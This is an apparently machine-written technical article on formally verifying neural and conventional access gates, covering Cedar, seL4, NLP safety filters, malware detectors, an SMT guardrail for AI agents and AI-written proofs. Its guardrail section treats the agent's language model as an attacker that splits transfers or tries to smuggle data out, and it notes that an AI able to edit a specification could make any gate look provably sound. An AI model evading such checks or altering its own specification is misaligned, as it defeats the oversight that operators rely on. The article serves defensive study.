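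### From the policy's words to the vector

All of these formulas are about vectors, while a written policy is about people, files and logins. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* calls the difference the *embedding gap*. If e is the encoder, the statement a security officer cares about is:

for every request q, if y(e(q)) > 0, then the policy permits q.

A policy over structured attributes can be stated and proved exactly. Suppose the policy allows users to open a file only if their clearance is at least as high as the file's classification and they have logged in with a second factor. Let r, s and t be the network's inputs for clearance, classification and second factor. The proof about the network establishes that r ≥ s and t = 1 whenever the network grants access. A second proof, about the encoder, must establish that r ≥ s implies sufficient clearance and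 that t = 1 implies a valid second factor.

The encoder's proof can fail even if the encoder always produces whole numbers in the right ranges. For example, a programmer might number the roles alphabetically, with admin as 0, guest as 1, manager as 2 and staff as 3. The theorem about the network would still be true, but guests would outrank administrators.

Yes-or-no attributes cause a smaller problem. Verifiers can handle the condition "t = 0 or t = 1" for an attribute t, but the number of cases grows quickly when there are many such attributes. The usual shortcut is to let t take any value from 0 to 1. A successful proof still covers all actual requests, but a failed one may return a counterexample such as t = 0.6, which no request can produce.

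### Access control learned from records

The encoder's proof assumes a written policy. The prototype in *Toward Deep Learning Based Access Control* instead learns from an organization's existing permissions. For each operation, it estimates the probability that the user should have access and grants the operation if that probability exceeds 0.5.

The researchers trained three kinds of network on 80% of the records in each of ten datasets and tested them on the rest. On most of the balanced datasets, the networks granted fewer than 5% of the requests they should have denied and more than 95% of those they should have allowed. One program that extracts explicit rules from the same records made very few wrongful grants but allowed at most a quarter of the legitimate requests. The networks were much more useful, but a 5% error rate would let through 500 of every 10,000 forbidden requests. The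 researchers measured these rates on test records and did not prove a limit on them.

Proving policy soundness would have been difficult even with a perfect verifier. In six of the eight synthetic datasets, the access rules used metadata that the researchers hid from the network, to imitate the messiness of real organizations. Two requests could therefore have the same vector but different correct answers. One of the two real datasets, from Amazon, also contained users with identical attributes and different permissions. A sound gate has to deny both requests whenever this happens, however it is trained. The only remedy is to give the encoder the missing information.

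*Machine Learning in Access Control* (Nobi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) surveys research from 2006 to early 2022 and identifies several other systems in which a trained model makes the decision. It lists the shortage of public data from real organizations and the difficulty of understanding a model's decisions among the open problems. The shields that Sarghaleh and Hazrati audited restore part of a written policy. A shield's list of refused requests is a forbidden region, so a verifier could also check the network directly against that list.

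### Which sentences are in the box?

Nobody knows how to write "this sentence asks for medical advice" or "this traffic is malicious" as inequalities on a vector, and such a formula may not exist. The SafeNLP benchmark from the verifier competition uses examples instead.

It has two networks, each with 30 inputs, 128 hidden ReLU neurons and two outputs. One recognizes questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and the other recognizes medical questions. A chatbot could use them as filters, to make sure it discloses what it is or declines to give medical advice. Kaulen and colleagues describe how the benchmark's creators built the properties:

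1. They took a sentence that the filter should catch, and generated variations by changing characters and words and by having the language model Vicuna rephrase it.
2. A larger network, Sentence-BERT, turned each variation into a vector.
3. They drew the smallest box containing all of these vectors. The property is that the filter catches every point in the box.

If "catch" means "deny", the benchmark's 1,080 boxes form a forbidden region. The best verifiers can prove or disprove the property for every box, but it is much harder to determine which sentences the boxes cover, because Sentence-BERT can't be run backwards to list the sentences whose vectors fall inside a box.

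Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, the study behind the benchmark, tested this by generating new variations of the sentences and counting how many fell inside the boxes. They compared several ways of drawing boxes, using networks of the same size as the benchmark's but without special training for robustness. The verifier was ERAN:

| Boxes | Machine questions: boxes proved | Machine questions: new variations inside | Medical: boxes proved | Medical: new variations inside |
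|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes of side 0.01 around each sentence | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Cubes of side 0.1 around each sentence | 0% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Boxes around generated variations | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |
| One large box | 0% | 50.91% | 0% | 37.13% |

The smallest cubes gave the most proofs, but for medical questions they contained only ten of 11,209 new variations. Choosing boxes by proof rate alone would therefore select the least useful ones. Boxes drawn around variations were a better compromise. Marabou, the more precise verifier, proved 11.69% of these boxes for machine questions and 61.57% for medical ones. Training the networks on the boxes raised the proof rate further.

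The coverage figures are optimistic. They include variations that fall inside boxes for which the proof failed. The new variations also came from the same sentences as the boxes, through the same kinds of changes, such as typos and altered verb tenses. A question worded in an entirely new way may well fall outside every box.

The boxes for machine questions cover less than 10⁻²² percent of the space that the training sentences span. This figure makes the coverage look worse than it is, because a cube with sides of 0.1 has a volume of only 10⁻³⁰ in 30 dimensions, and most of the space corresponds to no sentence. The share of sentences covered is a better measure, but nobody can compute it for every sentence a user might write.

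A box can also contain sentences that don't belong there. Vicuna rephrased a question about whether the user was talking to a human as one about whether the listener enjoys conversation. If the vectors for both questions fall in the same box, a correct proof guarantees that the filter treats both questions the same way. In a filter that blocks dangerous requests, this error is only a nuisance because it blocks a harmless sentence. But if the proof guarantees that everything in a box is allowed, any dangerous sentence in that box will get through. A security gate should therefore use boxes only to prove denials.

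The proof also leaves out most of the computation. The version of Sentence-BERT in the study has 22 million parameters, about 5,000 times as many as the filter the verifier checks.

### Malware detectors

In *Case Study*, Robinette, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2024) applied verifiers to networks that classify files as malicious or benign. The networks took each file as a vector of 2,381 features, such as its size, the randomness of its bytes and hashes of various properties. One classifier had no hidden layer, and the other two had 4 and 16 hidden neurons. All three were about 99% accurate.

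The researchers picked 100 files and tried to prove that small changes to the features could not change the answer. The verifiers were NNV and nnenum, and the changes were a percentage of each feature's range:

| Features that could change | Largest change | No hidden layer | 4 neurons | 16 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,381 | 0.01% | 94 | 99 | 100 |
| All 2,381 | 0.1% | 19 | 26–31 | 27–34 |
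| 39 continuous or counted features | 0.1% | 96 | 99 | 100 |
| 34 counted features | 1% | 68 | 88–90 | 91–92 |
| 5 continuous features | 10% | 56 | 81 | 82 |

Each entry is the number of files proved robust, given as a range where the two verifiers differed. Each file took about a second or less, so computing time is not the main reason for the low numbers in the second row. For the classifier without a hidden layer, the bounds are exact, so each of the other 81 files has a vector within the limit that gets the opposite answer, because thousands of tiny changes add up.

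Many of those vectors don't correspond to any file, since a yes-or-no feature cannot change by 0.1%. Robinette and colleagues therefore regard the results for continuous and counted features as more meaningful. But restricting the changes to 39 features also leaves out changes that an attacker could make. Renaming part of a program, for example, might change its hash features by far more than 0.1%. Only about 43% of the files were malicious, and the proofs about the benign ones show that small changes won't cause false alarms, which is useful but doesn't keep malware out.

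The researchers also tested networks that take a program as a 64 × 64 pixel image and identify its malware family. For changes of up to 2/255 per pixel, the verifiers proved between 76% and 86% of 125 images robust. Results differed widely between families. For two of the 25 families, NNV could not prove any image robust on any of the three networks, and an attacker can choose malware from one of those families.

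Monotonicity may be a better property for malware than robustness around samples. An attacker can easily add harmless text or unused functions to a file, but removing code the malware needs would break the malware. If adding such features never lowers a detector's malware score, padding a file cannot hide it. This holds for every file, including malware nobody has seen yet. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) also aims for guarantees that are not tied to particular samples.

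## How have ordinary access-control systems been proved correct?

Programmers have written access gates as ordinary code for decades, and a few of those gates have machine-checked proofs. Before those proofs existed, James Anderson set out the requirements for a trustworthy gate in a 1972 report for the US Air Force. He described a *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks every attempt to reach a protected resource. It must always run, resist tampering, and be small enough to analyze completely.

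The US government's catalogue of security controls still contains these three demands, as control AC-25. CSF Tools' *AC-25*, a copy of the entry, gives the reason for each. An attacker who can bypass or alter the monitor can ignore its decisions, and a monitor too large to analyze fully may contain an unnoticed flaw. None of the catalogue's baselines includes AC-25, not even the one for high-impact systems, so organizations adopt it by choice.

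The running gate is small enough. The other two requirements concern the server around it, because a proof of policy soundness does not cover requests that never reach the gate.

### Cedar's rules as theorems

Cedar is an open-source language for access policies from Amazon Web Services (AWS). An application sends each request to Cedar's authorizer, which evaluates the policies and returns allow or deny. The running gate's policy could look like this:

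```
permit (principal, action, resource)
when { resource.sensitivity <= principal.role };

forbid (principal, action, resource)
unless { context.secondFactor };
```

The principal is the user, and the context holds facts about the request. The authorizer allows a request exactly when it satisfies at least one permit policy and no forbid policy. If a user with role 3 asks for a resource of sensitivity 0 without a second factor, the request satisfies both policies above, so the authorizer denies it. The linear rule in the first section could let seniority make up for a missing factor, but in Cedar a single forbid overrides any number of permits.

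Cedar's developers wrote a model of the authorizer in Lean. Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, list the properties they proved. Four of them describe the decision:

- If a request satisfies any forbid policy, the answer is deny.
- If it satisfies no permit policy, the answer is deny.
- If the answer is allow, the request satisfied some permit policy.
- The order of the policies, and any duplicates, make no difference.

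These proofs are short because the model is almost a copy of the rule. AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development* walks through the first one. The proof assumes that a forbid policy is satisfied, expands the definition of the authorizer, and simplifies using one auxiliary theorem. Because a forbid policy is satisfied, F is not empty, so the authorizer must return deny.

The developers also proved that every function in the model terminates, and that the authorizer can safely skip policies that are irrelevant to a request. The hardest proof, which took 4,686 lines and 18 person-days, was about the validator. The validator checks policies against a schema that describes the application's data. The proof shows that a policy the validator accepts never causes a type error, as long as requests conform to the schema.

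This matters for security because Cedar ignores any policy whose evaluation fails. If an administrator misspelled `secondFactor` in the forbid policy above, that policy would fail on every request and Cedar would skip it. The permit policy would then let in senior users without a second factor. The validator catches the misspelling before the policy goes into use.

### A proved model and a tested program

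The program that makes decisions in production is separate from the Lean model and written in Rust. It has 15,693 lines, compared with the model's 1,673. Disselkoen and colleagues considered deploying the Lean program, but Lean had few libraries and few experienced developers. It also compiles to C, where a compiler bug could create a security hole. They judged the tools for verifying Rust code directly too limited at the time.

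The developers instead use differential testing to check that the Lean model and the Rust code agree. A generator produces random policies, data and requests, and both programs must give the same output. Each test runs for six hours a day, and most get through millions of inputs. For parts without a Lean model, such as the parser that reads policy text, the developers test properties of the Rust code directly. For example, printing a policy and reading it back should return the same policy.

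Work on the proofs exposed four bugs in the validator, including one that made it run forever on certain inputs. Testing found 21 more bugs, and the developers also list nine that it missed:

| Component | Lean model | Bugs found by testing | Known bugs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator and authorizer | yes | 6 | 2 |
| Validator | yes | 7 | 2 |
| Parsers and printer | no | 6 | 3 |
| Formatter | no | 2 | 0 |
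| Public programming interface | no | 0 | 2 |

Some of the disagreements between the Lean model and the Rust program came from mistakes in the model, which rejected a valid way of writing an internet address. In another case, the Rust program accepted octal numbers in addresses, where 010 means 8, and the model did not. These details matter for a policy that admits only certain addresses.

The most worrying of the missed bugs was in the Rust version of the operator `in`, which determines whether a user belongs to a group. The developers' generator had never produced an input that triggered the bug. An error in this operator can give someone the wrong role, even though every theorem about the Lean model remains true. The developers fixed the bug before they released Cedar as open source.

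Better generators reduce this risk. In a typical run, 35.5% of the conditions from one generator were just "true" or "false", which tests very little. A newer generator lowered the share to 9.7%. But testing still covers only a sample of inputs, and an attacker can choose one that was not tested.

### Can anyone but the owner view a photo?

A correct engine will still enforce a mistaken policy. To check the policy itself, Cedar's tools translate it into a formula and pass the formula to an SMT solver. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* gives the example of a photo-sharing service where owners may view their own photos and anyone may view a PNG or JPEG file that is not private.

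Suppose user p asks to view photo r. A request that the policy allows although p is not the owner would have to satisfy

(p = owner(r) or (image(r) and not private(r))) and p ≠ owner(r).

Here image(r) means that the file name ends in .png or .jpg. The solver may choose any user, any photo and any values for the three functions. The option p = owner(r) contradicts the last condition. The other option has a solution, such as Bob requesting a public JPEG that belongs to Alice. So a non-owner can view a photo, which the policy is meant to allow in this case.

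The administrator can then ask whether a non-owner can ever view a *private* photo. This adds the condition private(r), which also contradicts the second option. The formula now has no solution, so the policy never allows such a request, however many users and photos the service has.

The same method can compare two versions of a policy. In AWS's example, a developer splits the photo policy into three simpler ones, including a forbid policy for private files. The tool reports that the new version allows less than the old one, because the forbid policy also stops owners from viewing their own private photos. Checking soundness alone would have missed this mistake, since the new version allows nothing that the old one didn't.

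### Proving the translation correct

The solver checks a formula translated from the policy, so its answer applies to the policy only if the translation is correct. Cedar's designers restricted the language to make an exact translation possible. Policies have no general loops or side effects, and each policy can look up only a finite set of users, groups and resources (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024, *Cedar*).

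Group membership shows why the last restriction is useful. Cedar's groups cannot form a cycle, so a condition that requires team A to belong to team B and team B to belong to team A can never be true. A solver without this information would report a false counterexample. However, adding the rule "for all teams, no team belongs to itself" makes the problem undecidable in general, so the solver may time out or return "unknown". Cedar's translation therefore states the rule only for the teams that the policy can refer to, and Cutler and colleagues proved on paper that this is enough.

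Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, replaced the paper argument with a Lean proof for the full language. The central theorem is that a policy and its formula give the same result on every matching input. A first attempt, in the language Dafny, needed about 8,000 lines for only part of Cedar and was hard to maintain. Torlak then split the theorem into two properties:

- If the translator receives a request with no unknowns, it returns the same answer as Cedar's evaluator.
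- Filling in the unknowns after translation gives the same result as filling them in before.

For example, the condition "the course is at level 100" becomes the formula level(r) = 100. Setting level(r) to 100 after translation makes the formula true, and setting it before translation gives 100 = 100, which the translator simplifies to true. With both properties proved in general, the proof of the central theorem takes four lines.

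SymCert also has to turn the solver's solutions back into real requests. A solution may contain a cycle among groups that the policy never mentions, because the formula doesn't rule out such cycles. SymCert removes all memberships from those groups, which eliminates the cycle without affecting the decision. Torlak proved that the result is a valid request that violates the property, so SymCert gives no false alarms.

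The models took 158 hours of work, and the proofs took 505. After that, defining five analyses and proving them sound and complete took one working day. One checks whether a policy denies every request, and another checks whether two sets of policies allow the same requests. On eight example applications, typical queries took less than 40 milliseconds, and the tool found possible mistakes in three of the applications. An older AWS tool, Zelkova, answers about a billion queries a day on a simpler policy language, but its translation is incomplete and has no such machine-checked proof.

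SymCert's guarantee still depends on the solver being correct. If the solver wrongly reported that a formula had no solution, SymCert would approve a faulty policy, and it does not require a certificate that would expose the error. AWS runs a Rust version of SymCert in production. Daily differential testing compares it with the Lean version, so here too the production code is tested against a proved model but is not itself proved.

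### Access control in the seL4 kernel

Cedar relies on the application to call the authorizer and on the operating system to protect it. Every program depends on the operating system's *kernel*, which runs with full control of the hardware, so a flaw there can let an attacker alter or bypass any access check.

seL4 is a kernel of about 10,000 lines that its developers designed for proof. A program needs a *capability*, an unforgeable token for a particular object, to use memory or send a message. Of the kernel's six system calls, the only one that works without a capability gives up the processor to another program.

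Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, describe an access policy as a graph. Each node is a group of programs and their memory, and each arrow represents a kind of authority, such as reading, writing or sending messages. Suppose an untrusted group A may send messages to group B but has no other authority over it. Two theorems limit what A can do:

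- *Authority confinement*: if the system's state respects the graph before a kernel call, it still does afterwards, so A never gains authority that the graph doesn't show.
- *Integrity*: a kernel call by A changes only those parts of the system that the graph authorizes A to change.

For instance, a message from A may wake a program in B that was waiting for it. The integrity theorem permits this change but rules out any change to B's private memory. Since the first theorem guarantees that the graph still applies after each call, the integrity theorem can be applied again to the next call. Together the two theorems cover the whole run of the system, whatever code A contains. They don't apply to graphs that would allow authority to spread, such as one with an arrow that lets A pass its capabilities to B.

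A third theorem, a version of non-interference, covers confidentiality: A learns nothing about B's secrets unless the policy lets information flow from B to A.

### From the specification to machine code

Klein and colleagues proved these theorems about an abstract specification, which describes the effect of every kernel call without the details of the code. They then used *refinement*, a proof that a lower-level description allows only behavior that the higher-level one allows. One refinement proof connects the specification to a detailed design, and another connects the design to the C code, so a property such as integrity also holds for the C code.

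This saved a lot of work. Proving confinement and integrity together took 7.4 person-months. The earlier proof that the C code implements the specification took 11 person-years, or about 20 including the tools the team built for it, according to Heiser (2026), in *seL4*. That proof was 200,000 lines long and covered 8,500 lines of C.

A separate tool checks the machine code of each compiled function against its C source, using two SMT solvers and a formal model of the processor, so nobody has to trust the compiler. By 2014 it worked for all the C functions in the original proof at a moderate level of compiler optimization, and for 79% of functions at the level the developers normally used. The moderate setting typically made system calls 15% to 25% slower, which Klein and colleagues considered acceptable for the most critical systems.

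Cedar has no equivalent of this chain of proofs, since only tests connect its Rust program to its Lean model. The seL4 result is relevant to a neural gate because it shows that a proof can extend to the compiled program, but that extending it can take far more work than proving the security theorems.

### Where seL4 still has bugs

The seL4 proofs assume that the hardware, a small amount of hand-written assembly code, the kernel's startup code, and the operations that manage the processor's caches all work correctly. They cover only one processor core. Trustworthy Systems, the group that created seL4, acknowledges that the confidentiality theorem also leaves out timing. A program might therefore learn a secret from how long an operation takes.

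The coverage also varies by processor type. Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains the proofs, did not complete the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors until August 2026. According to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, none of the verified versions accounts for the hardware that controls which memory a device can reach.

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no functional defects in verified code since 2009, despite continued use and testing. Over the same period, developers found small defects in every kind of unverified code. *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a recent example. On 32-bit Arm processors, a program could crash the kernel by requesting cache maintenance for memory that was no longer mapped. The proofs did not rule out this crash because they assume that cache operations are correct. Version 17.0.0 fixed further problems outside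 the scope of the proofs, and *seL4 News* credits Anthropic with reporting several of them.

### Designing code for proof

Cedar's developers could restrict their language, and seL4's developers changed the kernel to make it easier to prove correct. Most seL4 calls first check the caller's authority and arguments without changing anything. They then carry out the operation, which can no longer fail. The proof for these calls therefore doesn't need to cover half-finished operations that the kernel must undo.

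When an application asks the kernel to create an object, it must supply the memory from its own share, so each piece of that memory belongs to a known application. Klein and colleagues found this known ownership essential for stating integrity and confidentiality.

About 80% of the properties in the design proof concern invariants, facts that must stay true while the kernel runs. Many parts of the kernel depend on each other, so a change in one place can break an invariant elsewhere. Heiser reports that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size, which is a strong reason to keep a gate small.

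In both systems, the developers could also define exactly what a policy means before proving anything about the code. The running gate has the same advantages because each of its two neurons enforces one condition, much like the two Cedar policies above. A trained gate could make the same 32 decisions with both conditions spread across all its neurons. Its proof could not proceed rule by rule and would have to rely on bounds and case splits instead.

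## What would a complete machine-checked proof for a neural gate require?

A proof that the network never allows a forbidden request is only one part of a proof about the whole system. The complete theorem would be:

whenever the system performs an action, the policy permits that action at that moment.

In the running example, the gate controls the release of a file to a user, and the proof can work backwards from a released file. If the server releases files only when the gate allows it, the gate must have allowed this request. The gate is a compiled program, so the compiled code must match its source, the source's arithmetic must match the network in the proof, and both must use the same weights. The network's soundness theorem then gives r ≥ s and t = 1. If the encoder set these values correctly, the user had a high enough role and had presented a second factor. Those facts must still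 hold when the file leaves the server, and the formal policy must match what the organization intends.

| Obligation | Status |
|---|---|
| A formal policy | Done for structured attributes, as in Cedar; no known method for most rules about the meaning of a text |
| An encoder that reports the facts truly | Within reach for the encoder's code; no known method for the truth of the records it reads |
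| The same weights in the proof and the program | Within reach |
| The network property | Done for small networks |
| Agreement between arithmetic and code | Easy with whole-number weights; within reach for small floating-point gates |
| Correct compilation | Done for ordinary software |
| A gate that always runs and that nobody can alter | Done for seL4's own access checks; within reach for a small server built on seL4 |
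| Facts that still hold when the action happens | Within reach for facts the system controls; no known method for the rest |

Nobody appears to have met all eight obligations for a single neural gate.

### All 32 cases in Lean

With whole-number weights, the network property for the running gate fits in a few lines of Lean:

```
def allows (r s t : ℤ) : Bool :=
  0 < 1 - 2 * max 0 (s - r) - 2 * max 0 (1 - t)

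def permits (r s t : ℤ) : Bool :=
  s ≤ r && t = 1

theorem gate_sound : ∀ (r s : Fin 4) (t : Fin 2),
    allows r s t → permits r s t := by decide
```

`Fin 4` is the type of the numbers 0 to 3, and `Fin 2` contains 0 and 1. The `decide` tactic evaluates the statement for every combination, and the kernel checks the result. The table shows the scores, first with the second factor and then without it:

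| | s = 0 | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0 | 1, −1 | −1, −3 | −3, −5 | −5, −7 |
| r = 1 | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | −1, −3 | −3, −5 |
| r = 2 | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | −1, −3 |
| r = 3 | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |

Ten of the 32 scores are positive. All ten come from inputs with r ≥ s and t = 1, so the theorem holds. The same 32 cases also prove a stronger statement, with an equals sign in place of the theorem's arrow, that the gate allows exactly what the policy permits.

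Enumeration is no longer feasible with the 64-bit identifier as an input, but the short argument from the first section still works. Lean's `omega` tactic automates such arguments for whole numbers.

Once Lean accepts the theorem, one still has to trust:

- Lean's logic and its kernel;
- that `permits` expresses the organization's policy;
- that the deployed program computes `allows`;
- that the server obeys the answer, and that r, s and t are true of the user and the file.

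A person can check the second item by reading one line. The last two items contain most of the remaining work.

### From the network to the released file

The simplest way to guarantee that the program uses the weights used in the proof is to write them into it as constants, so that a proof about the compiled code also covers the weights. If the weights are in a separate file, the program can compare the file's cryptographic hash with the hash recorded in the proof. This relies on the standard but unproved assumption that nobody can find two files with the same hash.

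However, two networks with identical weights can still differ. George and colleagues point out that some export tools record only the operations performed in one run. Any branch that run didn't take is missing from the exported network, so a proof about the exported network doesn't cover that branch.

To make sure the gate always runs, a designer could put it in a small program on seL4 and give only that program the capability to read the files. The web server could then request files but not open them. seL4's integrity theorem would also guarantee that the web server can't change the gate's weights in memory. The designer would still have to prove that the small program consults the gate before every release, and that it releases the same file the gate evaluated. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* uses the term "unembedding function" for the step from a network's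 output back to the real problem.

Facts can also change between the check and the action. Suppose the gate reads a role level of 2, an administrator lowers it to 1, and the server then releases a file of sensitivity 2. Every calculation was correct, but the policy forbids the release. If the roles are in a database that the server controls, the server can lock the user's record until the release is complete.

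Another option is to leave a margin. If a role can fall by at most one level while a request is pending, the first neuron can become ReLU(s − r + 1), so the gate requires r ≥ s + 1. The gate then allows six of the 32 requests instead of ten. The proof by Daggitt and colleagues about a car in a crosswind also relies on known limits. A margin doesn't help with the second factor, which is either valid or not, so the server has to check it again at release.

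An organization can also avoid the problem by defining permission according to the facts at the time of the check. This makes the theorem easier to prove, but a user can then receive a file just after losing the right to it.

### What to prove again after a change

A gate needs new proofs as it changes, but usually not all of them:

| Change | What to prove again |
|---|---|
| New weights | The network property, and the machine-code proof if the weights are in the code |
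| A fifth role level | The network property, with 40 cases instead of 32; nothing if the proof already covers any number of levels |
| A new feature | The policy, the encoder and the network property |
| A new compiler or processor | The machine-code proof |
| New server code | That the gate always runs and that its facts are still current |

Dividing the proof as Daggitt and colleagues did keeps the surrounding system out of the first row.

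If the organization tightens a rule, the old gate may be unsound as soon as the new rule takes effect, so the replacement gate and its proof must be ready before then. A new proof is less urgent when a rule is relaxed, because the old gate is still sound, though stricter than necessary.

### Ordinary code and a rule with a veto

A policy as simple as the one in the running example doesn't need a neural gate, because `permits` is already a program, with two comparisons, and can be deployed in place of the network. Doing so removes the obligations about weights, the network property and the network's arithmetic. The other five obligations apply either way.

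Another design keeps the network but lets the rule overrule it:

```
theorem veto_sound (net : Bool) (r s t : ℤ) :
    (net && permits r s t) → permits r s t := by simp
```

Here `net` can be the answer of any network. The theorem doesn't depend on the weights, so it still holds after any retraining. It also holds for the backdoored gate, because a user with the secret identifier still has to satisfy the rule.

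The network can still make the system useless by denying everything. The network and the rule also need separate memory, since a bug in the network's software could otherwise overwrite the rule's result. The veto enforces only what the rule contains, which was also true of the shields that Sarghaleh and Hazrati audited.

### A guardrail for agents

AI agents are language models that act through tools, for example by sending money or running commands. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, describe a veto for such agents and treat the language model itself as the attacker. The agent must submit each action as structured data, such as the amount and recipient of a transfer. Fixed code translates the data into a formula j, and the SMT solver Z3 checks whether

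A ∧ j ∧ Φ

has a solution. A describes the current state and Φ contains the safety rules. If there is a solution, the action goes ahead, and if not, the system blocks it.

The check can catch an attack that the agent splits into steps, because A can include earlier actions. If the daily limit is $10,000, a checker that looks at each transfer separately would pass two transfers of $6,000 in one day, but the second contradicts the rules when A includes the first.

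In tests with a money-transfer task, no attack succeeded and the guardrail blocked no legitimate action. The solver took 0.44 milliseconds on average. In a simulated company network, an agent tried for 12 rounds to smuggle data out and failed. Wu and colleagues present these tests as illustrations of the mechanism, not as statistical evidence.

Their security theorem is proved by induction, in prose rather than in a proof assistant. If the first state is safe, every later state is too, because each step either changes nothing or passes the check. The theorem assumes that an action has exactly the effects in its formula, that the agent cannot alter the rules, and that every action goes through the check. "Provably secure" here means secure if someone else ensures that these assumptions hold, and they are among the hardest things to ensure for a gate.

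A solution shows only that the action is compatible with the rules, which is weaker than showing that it obeys them. If Φ is the running policy and the formulas fix r = 3 and s = 0 but leave out t, a solution exists with t = 1, so the action goes ahead even if the user has no second factor. The design avoids this problem as long as A and j fix every value in the rules. Wu and colleagues bind each action's parameters as constants, but a programmer could still forget one.

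A safer check would test whether A ∧ j ∧ ¬Φ has a solution, and allow the action only if it has none. A missing value would then lead to a denial. The system must also confirm that A ∧ j has a solution, because the check would otherwise allow the action whenever the facts contradict each other.

### Private experts inside a language model

Huang and Singh (2026), in *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, control which modules run in a *mixture-of-experts* language model. Such a model contains many alternative modules, called experts, and a router that scores them for each piece of text and runs the k with the highest scores. Huang and Singh added private experts to two existing models and trained only the new parts. If a request lacks authorization, the software adds −∞ to every private expert's score before the router chooses. A trusted service supplies the authorization, so a user cannot change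 it with a clever prompt.

The central claim is that an unauthorized request never runs a private expert. In tests, no private expert ran during any of the 96 events in which the system had to deny access. Independent counters attached to the experts matched the system's own logs. In a comparison test, parts of a conventional add-on adapter fitted with an on-off switch still ran 1,225 times when the adapter should have been off.

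A short proof could show that if every private expert's score is −∞ and at least k public experts have finite scores, the top k cannot include a private expert, whatever the weights are. Huang and Singh have tested this claim but not proved it, and they list the routing code among the components that the user must trust. A proof about that code would also have to rule out overflow. If a private expert's score had already reached +∞, adding −∞ would give "not a number", and how that value ranks depends on the software.

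Even with a proof, an unauthorized user might lose very little capability without the private experts. Huang and Singh don't claim that the public part of the model lacks these experts' abilities. On one test of tool use, the private experts raised the success rate from 50.7% to 72.0%. On another, with 160 problems, the rate was 14.4% with them and 15.0% without. The method controls which computation takes place. Huang and Singh leave tools and actions to separate authorization, so a server that uses the method would still need a gate for those.

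### When a network earns its place

A network can add denials on top of a rule. For example, it could deny requests that the rule permits but that seem to come from someone using a stolen password. No formula defines such requests, but the network needs no proof because the veto theorem still guarantees soundness.

A proof about the network is more valuable if refusing to act is dangerous. A server can always deny a request, but a moving car has to be steered somehow, so a veto must replace the network's output with a safe action. Sometimes a simple one exists. In the crosswind example, the network's output has to stay within 1.25 of x₁ − 2x₀, where x₀ and x₁ are the current and previous sensor readings. A controller that outputs exactly x₁ − 2x₀ meets this condition without a network. A network is worth having there only if it improves something else, such as comfort or fuel use, while staying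 within the limit.

A veto on single requests also cannot enforce properties that compare two requests. Suppose a network behind the rule allows a user with role 2 to open a file but denies the same file to a user with role 3. The policy permits both requests, so the rule vetoes neither. Preventing this requires a proof that the network is monotone, or a design that guarantees it.

### Proofs written by AI

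Writing proofs about compiled programs used to take experts years. Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (December 2025) that AI would make this work far cheaper, because a language model can keep trying until the proof checker accepts its proof.

Anthropic and the company Theorem reported a large-scale example in October 2026, in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. They started from *fuzz tests*, which feed many automatically generated inputs to a program and watch for crashes. Anthropic's model Claude proved, and Rocq's kernel checked, that the compiled test programs exit normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 test programs for 123 open-source libraries and that the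 work took a few weeks.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports a total of about 180 million lines of Rocq, or around 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

The proofs apply to single-threaded programs on a RISC-V processor, within a model of Linux and a fixed amount of memory. The model excludes faulty hardware and code that the program loads while running. The libraries may also have bugs that these tests would never reveal.

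Freedom from crashes is a weak property for a gate, because a gate that allows every request never crashes. However, a failed assertion also counts as a failure, so a developer could put the policy into the test:

```
assert(!allows(r, s, t) || (s <= r && t == 1));
```

A proof that this assertion never fails, for any input, would establish policy soundness for the compiled gate. If the weights are constants in the program, the same proof would meet the obligations for the weights, the network property, the arithmetic and the compilation. Nobody appears to have tried this with a neural gate, but the running example is much smaller than the libraries that Claude handled.

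Other groups have since produced similar proofs for more common processors. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a proof about the complete run of a 64-bit x86 program on Linux, which Zellic and V12 believe is the first of its kind. In November, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, proved security properties of the unmodified Arm machine code of the library behind the Signal messaging protocol. These include forward secrecy, meaning that someone who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages.

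AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean for the Signal proofs. The result depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor definitions that people have to trust. An agent wrote the specifications under human guidance, while other agents worked on the proofs unsupervised. The same division of labour makes sense for a gate, because an AI system that could change `permits` could make any gate provably sound.

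Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that when proofs take this little work, stating the right theorem takes up a larger share of the effort. In their example, an engineer at Anthropic had Claude translate a software library into Lean and got 16 sets of fixes from a few short prompts. The bugs were real, but Tolmach and Klaus point out that such a run doesn't show the code is correct, because any proof is about the translated model. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is also optimistic about the technology but warns that people mean many different things by "formally verified".

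Another part of the Anthropic project illustrates the difficulty. OpenNET reports that Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it follows a formal definition of Python's behaviour. The team then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both this interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the differences were known edge cases. Only this testing, not the proof, supports the claim that the formal definition matches the Python people use.

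### Can proofs make AI safe in general?

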